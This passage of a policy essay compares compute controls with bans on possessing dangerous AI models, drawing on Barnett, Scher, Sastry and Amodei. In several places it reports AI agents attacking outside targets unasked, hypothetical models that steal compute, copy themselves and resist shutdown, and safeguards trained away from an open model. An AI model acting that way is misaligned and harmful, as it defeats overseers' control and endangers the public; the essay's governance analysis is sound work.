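Defenders of compute controls can accept all of this and reply that the most advanced models still require the most compute. Better methods are available to everyone, so the developer with the most chips gets the most from them. A control on large clusters would then still cover the developers who matter most.

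There is good evidence for the first part of the reply, that some improvements in method help more as the training run gets larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a design that saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Researchers at MIT FutureTech tested this by training models with older and newer methods at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 x 10^16. They report in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that improvements of this kind account for most of the gains in pretraining over the last decade. But their runs stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so they had to extrapolate by five orders of magnitude to reach the size of modern models.

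If they are right, small developers gain less from each discovery than large ones do. A cap on training runs would also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers could not find or test methods that help only in runs above the cap. Davidson thinks this effect is small, at least for AI companies that check their progress every few months.

The reply describes the last few years less well. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss, so nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Compute still mattered, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning use a lot of it, but regulators could learn little about which model was better from the size of its pretraining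 run.

Even where the reply is correct, it only addresses who leads. That may be enough for a government using export controls to stay ahead of a rival, but a ban is meant to prevent anyone from building a model with a certain level of ability. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is dangerous, a model with the same abilities is still dangerous when someone else can train it with 10^24, even if the leader has since built something better.

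A dangerous ability will probably appear first in a few very large projects. The table of yearly rates shows how long everyone else would need to reach it with a hundredth of the compute. Governments could use this warning time to strengthen defences, but only if the developers of those projects tell them what their models can do.

### How quickly each regime can revise its rules

All three regimes need to change their lists when methods change, but they do so at very different speeds. This has hardly mattered for nuclear material. The IAEA's board can amend the lists of equipment and activities that governments must report under the Additional Protocol, and changes take effect four months after adoption.

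American chip rules change fastest. The November 2026 rule on rented computing took three days, so buyers and allies had no say and no time to plan.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law, and must consider better algorithms and more efficient hardware when it does. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for updating the threshold automatically. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

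The last two columns of the table show how much the compute needed for a given model would fall while officials waited, if each procedure governed a compute limit.

| Procedure | Time | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip rule, November 2026 | 3 days | Almost nothing | 3% |
| EU threshold, objection period only | 3 months | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| Additional Protocol lists, after the board's vote | 4 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
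| Chemical schedules, if nobody objects | About 1 year | 3 times | 60 times |
| Chemical schedules, as for the Novichoks | Nearly 20 months | 6 times | 900 times |

A compute treaty that used the procedure for chemicals would be out of date before each change took effect, at least at the faster rates. Negotiators could instead write a yearly reduction into the text and let a technical body adjust it. Sastry and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of controlled technologies for much the same reason.

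Officials would also have to agree on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26, because leading developers use more compute every year and the old figure catches too many models. That is sensible if the threshold is meant to pick out the largest developers. Barnett wants limits to fall because each FLOP yields more capability as methods improve, which is sensible if the aim is to keep developers from reaching a fixed level of danger.

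Each time a limit is lowered, it also affects more people. Adding the Novichoks to Schedule 1 inconvenienced almost nobody, because nobody had a peaceful use for them. If the threshold for the draft agreement's ban had to fall threefold a year from 10^24 FLOP, it would be about 4 x 10^21 FLOP after five years. Sixteen chips can do that much computation in a week, so the ban would cover work that university departments and small companies do routinely.

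## Whether input control can replace a ban on possession

Judging a treaty that limits AI training without banning possession of dangerous models would require answering four questions: whether the control acts before the dangerous capability exists, whether anything catches people who evade it, whether a legal duty backs it, and who bears the cost.

The nuclear regime has decent answers to the first three, since inspectors check the material before anyone builds a bomb and the regime is backed by a ban. Chemical controls are also backed by a ban, but they came late, when members already held tens of thousands of tonnes of agent. Without a ban, the value of a control on compute would depend almost entirely on acting in time.

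### Ten thousand chips to train, sixteen to run

CNAS's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) treats nuclear governance as a ready template, because governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling weapons-grade uranium and plutonium while letting peaceful nuclear energy spread. But those controls enforced a ban. Barnett gives a better reason to think AI governance might work without one, starting from a difference in scale. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it.

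The number of chips needed to run a trained model depends largely on memory, because the chips must hold all the model's weights to run it at a useful speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold one of the largest open models, which takes up about one terabyte. That is within the 16 chips that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

| | Training a leading model | Running it afterwards |
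|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 to 100,000 | About 16 |
| Power, at 1.25 kilowatts per chip | 12.5 to 125 megawatts | 20 kilowatts |
| Cost | At least $100 million to rent the compute for 10^26 FLOP in early 2024 | About $500,000 to buy the chips in 2025 |
| Who could manage it | A few companies and governments | A small business |

The rental figure is from Sastry and colleagues. If the 16 chips ran at the speed that earlier calculations assumed for training, they could generate about 3,200 words a second, roughly the combined reading speed of 800 people. They would be slower in practice, but still fast enough to be useful.

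Inspectors can plausibly watch every site with 10,000 chips, but not every pair of servers in every office. Nobody can yet prove that a developer has deleted a model either, so Barnett concludes that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained at all. On this view, a compute control can replace a possession ban because no dangerous models would exist for anyone to possess.

Controlling inputs also lets officials act earlier than regulating abilities directly would. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, grants that rules tied to what a model can do would be more direct, but tests of ability come only after training. A developer has to plan its compute in advance, so officials can ask questions before training starts.

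Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help someone build another that would, or be modified to do either. This includes a model that is harmless to talk to but good at AI research. Losing such a model would be especially serious for a compute control. Once training ended, the 10,000 chips that trained it could run more than 600 copies, which could look for methods that need less compute without another large training run.

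The argument holds only if governments act soon enough. Barnett considered the models of August 2026 safe enough for anyone to keep running. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Barnett is asking which models a treaty should cover, whereas Amodei is extrapolating from an incident. But if Amodei is right, a treaty that took several years to negotiate would arrive after the models it was meant to prevent.

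Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return lies, and so recommends acting early. That is reasonable advice for precautions with few downsides, such as recording where chips are. It is less persuasive as a reason to ban training, because the same uncertainty would have supported a ban in 2020 and will support one in any later year. A government has to weigh that uncertainty against the harm a ban would do. For now, Barnett himself wants governments to track hardware, keep the chip supply chain concentrated and develop monitoring, so that they could impose a ban later.

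### A second copy

An input control on weapons still works after it has failed once, because each additional bomb or tonne of gas needs more material. The freeze on plutonium production that North Korea accepted in 1994 was worth having even if the country already had enough plutonium for a bomb or two. Poorly made sarin deteriorates within months, so a government that wants a usable stock may have to keep producing it.

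An AI model can be copied without more training compute, and it does not deteriorate. If a control on training fails once, it can still delay a more capable successor, but it does not restrict the model that has already been trained.

How much control governments could regain would depend on who had the weights. If only the developer had them, Barnett would at a minimum have inspectors monitor what the developer's chips were running and watch for anyone smuggling the weights out. Inspectors might look for forbidden work, such as weapons design or AI research, or check that the chips ran only approved models. To contain the model everywhere, governments would also have to move the small clusters that the draft agreement leaves alone into monitored sites. If rival states did not trust the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off. Inspectors could easily confirm that the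 chips had no power, but hospitals, banks and everyone else would lose their AI services.

Theft could end this stage. Belfield cites RAND's five-level security scale. As of September 2024, no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Keeping out a hostile intelligence service requires a higher level.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no site left to monitor. Safeguards built into the model offer little protection, because a user can train them away. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who did this to Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, with $200 and one chip. So *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in Arms Control Today, reasonably treats a laboratory's decision to release a model as a matter of international security. Current legal compute thresholds do not prohibit a company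 from publishing a model that crossed them.

Barnett also considers models that could rent or steal computing power, copy themselves and resist being shut down. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, including trying to shut down the global internet and using nuclear-style electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

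Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in methods, new methods that need far less compute, the creation of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can act on its own. He thinks governments could undo others, such as lobbying by AI companies or a state's refusal to admit inspectors. The ratings are his judgement, but the last three of the five are hard to dispute because nobody has a way to recall a model's files.

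### Buying time for defences

Sastry and colleagues expect less from compute controls. They think these controls may determine when a capability spreads, to whom and for what purpose, but not whether it spreads. Governments would use the delay to prepare, and society could use the leading developers' models to build defences before everyone else caught up. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be two years behind.

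By this standard, a control can succeed without replacing a possession ban, even if it eventually fails, but only if someone uses the time it provides.

Whether two years is enough depends on the danger. If defenders get a model that finds software flaws before attackers get it, they can search their own code, and one repair can protect every copy of a program. An engineered disease is harder to defend against, because defenders have to make, test and distribute a physical vaccine, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction in reply to people who would rather adapt to advanced AI than stop it. They expect some technologies to favour the attacker permanently. Even where defence eventually wins, they foresee a period when AI systems can attack critical networks that nobody has yet secured.

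The delay also applies only to capabilities that need a lot of compute. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Sastry and colleagues warn that a small, specialised model of this kind could be dangerous, and that compute controls would either miss it or burden a lot of harmless work trying to catch it. They would reserve preventive controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims, and leave other harms to fines, lawsuits and ordinary law.

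### Standards instead of non-proliferation

The critics in AI Frontiers think governments should manage the use of AI instead of trying to prevent its spread. They take as their models the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization and other bodies that set standards for things many people already have. They argue that pursuing an atomic agency for AI diverts effort from this more practical work.

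Their best argument is that keeping a state behind achieves much less with AI than with nuclear weapons. A state with one old atomic bomb is in a very different position from a state with none, but a state whose AI model is two years behind the best is only somewhat worse off than the leader. If free models slightly behind the leading ones are good enough for most companies, criminals and armies, controlling the largest training runs will not affect most of the important uses.

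The critics concede that superintelligence could be an exception, but in June 2025 they called the idea ambiguous and unproven. The events that alarmed Amodei in 2026 weaken that reply, although they do not prove that one decisive step exists. The comparison with aviation fits AI companies that serve customers, which like airlines have a name, an address and a licence to lose, but it does not fit an unknown person running downloaded weights on 16 chips. Standards would govern the companies well, and these account for most AI use, but they would barely affect the person a possession ban is meant to stop.

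Some opponents object to restraint itself. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, begin with the premise that AI could amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* adds that there is no clear historical example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This counts against using the chemical treaty as a precedent, because governments gave up nerve gas when they had other weapons that their armies often preferred. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol banning blinding lasers as proof that states can forbid a weapon before it spreads, but armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. If AI becomes as useful as its developers expect, the United States and China will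 have no comparable substitute for it.

### Surveillance, and who pays

Even supporters of compute controls worry about the power they would give to whoever runs them. Sastry and colleagues warn that the wrong people could gain control of a tool for switching off chips remotely, that a central record of who computes what would attract thieves, and that companies might manipulate the rules to hurt competitors. They also note that governments have long used centralised power to suppress dissent. Their remedies include exempting small-scale computing, reporting publicly on how officials use their powers, and letting courts review the decisions.

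The draft agreement would intrude further, because governments would restrict research that advances general AI abilities as well as monitor data centres. They would check compliance through intelligence work and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Such a small number makes the task manageable, but those people would be watched, possibly for decades, without having done anything wrong.

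Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply for anyone who thinks such a system is near, but a sceptic would see it as comparing a certain loss of liberty with an imagined one. The surveillance might also outlast the danger, as emergency powers often do.

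To enforce a ban on possessing a one-terabyte model file, police would have to search private computers, including those of people who had never trained anything. Controlling compute by inspecting a few hundred large data centres is far less intrusive, as long as the compute threshold stays high enough to leave ordinary users alone. This advantage shrinks as methods improve and the threshold falls.

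The burdens would also fall unevenly between countries. Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their agreement as the loss of useful AI, losses to industry and investors, the risk of secrets leaking to inspectors, and the end of the American lead. An executive council led by the United States and China would run the agreement, and countries outside it could not lawfully own chips that might contribute to superintelligence. Belfield's milder scheme resembles the bargain in the NPT. An international AI agency would set safeguards, and only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. He expects the domestic rules behind it to apply to five to ten very large companies, because only they could afford the biggest training runs. He acknowledges that the scheme would lose much of its purpose if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train with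 far less of it or across many small sites.

### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei wants to slow AI development without banning any size of training run. In June 2026 he had already written that export controls and transparency laws, which keep options open for later, were "not enough". His September essay gave two reasons for going further. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

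He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with China. He regards the evaluators as the key to verification, and Anthropic committed to admitting them. This has a precedent in banking, where some regulators station supervisors inside banks.

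An evaluator inside a company can learn things that a chip inspector can't, such as what a training run is for, whether staff ignored a warning, and whether an earlier model helped design the new one. But the evaluator needs the company's cooperation or a law that compels it. This method doesn't work against a state that refuses to cooperate, or against someone who already has the weights.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that careful developers can build it safely. He proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60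 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. The government could also block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

Amodei would keep input controls for use against rivals. His essay supports three bills on chips and exports, including the Chip Security Act, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own.

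Critics have focused on the numbers. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days as a first step. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much delay the measures would bring, using the forecasting model of his group, the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
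| Wait of 60 to 90 days, required from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's wait of 14 days, if it lasted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These medians come from very wide ranges and depend on the group's own assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He wants to pause AI research and development immediately and negotiate a deal with China, resuming slow progress only if the negotiations fail. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the offer to a driver in thick fog near a cliff who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

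Amodei's company would lose business in a pause, which is a reason to examine his claim that one is infeasible. The evidence is mixed. Scher and colleagues accept that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They also accept that the political will for a joint halt did not exist in 2025, but think fear could create it. Amodei and his critics agree that a country gains little from stopping alone, but disagree over whether the others could ever be brought to stop too.

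Lifland and Amodei also disagree about whether to control inputs or abilities. Amodei would block models that reached certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A capability rule targets the danger directly, but officials would have to make contested judgements with immature tests. A compute cap is easier to state in numbers, but enforcing it would still take someone inside the company, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon.

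### A prohibition backed by input controls

The two approaches might be combined as they are in the chemical treaty, whose declarations and inspections support a ban defined by purpose. Scher and colleagues have drafted part of an equivalent for AI. Under Article I of their agreement, no party may "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence by any means. The agreement's limits on chips, training and research support that ban, much as safeguards support the NPT.

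The proposed AI prohibition is narrower than the chemical one. It covers only AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, so a less capable model that could help someone design a pathogen would be allowed if its developer had kept within the other limits. It also covers only making and deploying such a system, whereas members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also may not "stockpile or retain" their weapons. A fuller rule would add a general purpose criterion for AI and a cap on ability, and would cover publishing and running a dangerous model as well as making and holding one.

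Under a ban on possession, someone who evaded the compute control by training a dangerous model below the threshold, or by stealing one, would be breaking the law. Employees would have a clear offence to report, and governments that learned of a hidden copy could seize it without first proving how much compute had gone into it. Syria's chlorine attacks show the limits of such a ban, since the Chemical Weapons Convention made them illegal but did not prevent them.

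Inspectors could check some parts of a combined rule much better than others.

| Duty | What inspectors could check | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train above the limit | Chips, computing time and sample reruns at declared sites | Runs on smuggled chips or across many small sites |
| Not to run a dangerous model on a large scale | The work that large clusters are doing | Use on a few chips |
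| Not to publish a dangerous model | Public websites | Quiet sharing among a few people |
| Not to hold a dangerous model | Known developers, through evaluators and interviews | Copies kept anywhere else |
| To use a model only for permitted purposes | Whether its abilities and scale of use fit the stated purpose | What its owner intends |

A breach of the ban on publishing models would be obvious within hours, because a publisher wants people to find the file, but by then it would be too late to undo. The ban would therefore have to work by deterrence. It might well deter companies, which have staff, assets and reputations, and the companies that can afford to train leading models are the ones whose releases matter most. This makes the ban the least burdensome addition to a compute control, though it would seriously harm developers who depend on open models if officials drew the line too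 low.

Rival governments would put little trust in the parts of the combined rule that nobody can check. Washington and Beijing could rely on each other's training limits if inspectors were in the data centres, but each would have to assume that the other might have kept a forbidden model. The rule would therefore give them assurance about future models but only a legal claim about existing ones. That claim would have some value, but neither government would rely on it for its security.

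The rule would also not prevent an open breach. A government that expelled the inspectors from data centres holding a million chips could do 10^26 FLOP in about three days, at the speed assumed earlier. Preparing the data and refining the model would take longer, but other states would still have little time to respond. The IAEA faces a similar problem with plutonium metal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger and note that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. It relies instead on sanctions and, as a last resort, on other states disrupting the project.

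*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* raises an older alternative, an international monopoly on developing AI. Monitoring could then be less invasive, because inspectors would only have to show that a large project existed outside the monopoly, as under the 1946 plan for atomic energy. But governments would give up some sovereignty, and the worries about concentrated power would apply fully to the monopoly.

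The date of an agreement would matter more for AI than it did for chemical weapons. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention when the weapons had existed for almost 80 years, and it could still remove them because inspectors watched members destroy their declared stocks. Unless someone finds a way to verify that a model has been deleted, inspectors could not do the same under an AI treaty signed after a dangerous model exists. The treaty's ban on possessing that model would rely on the holder's word, and its controls on training would apply only to later models.
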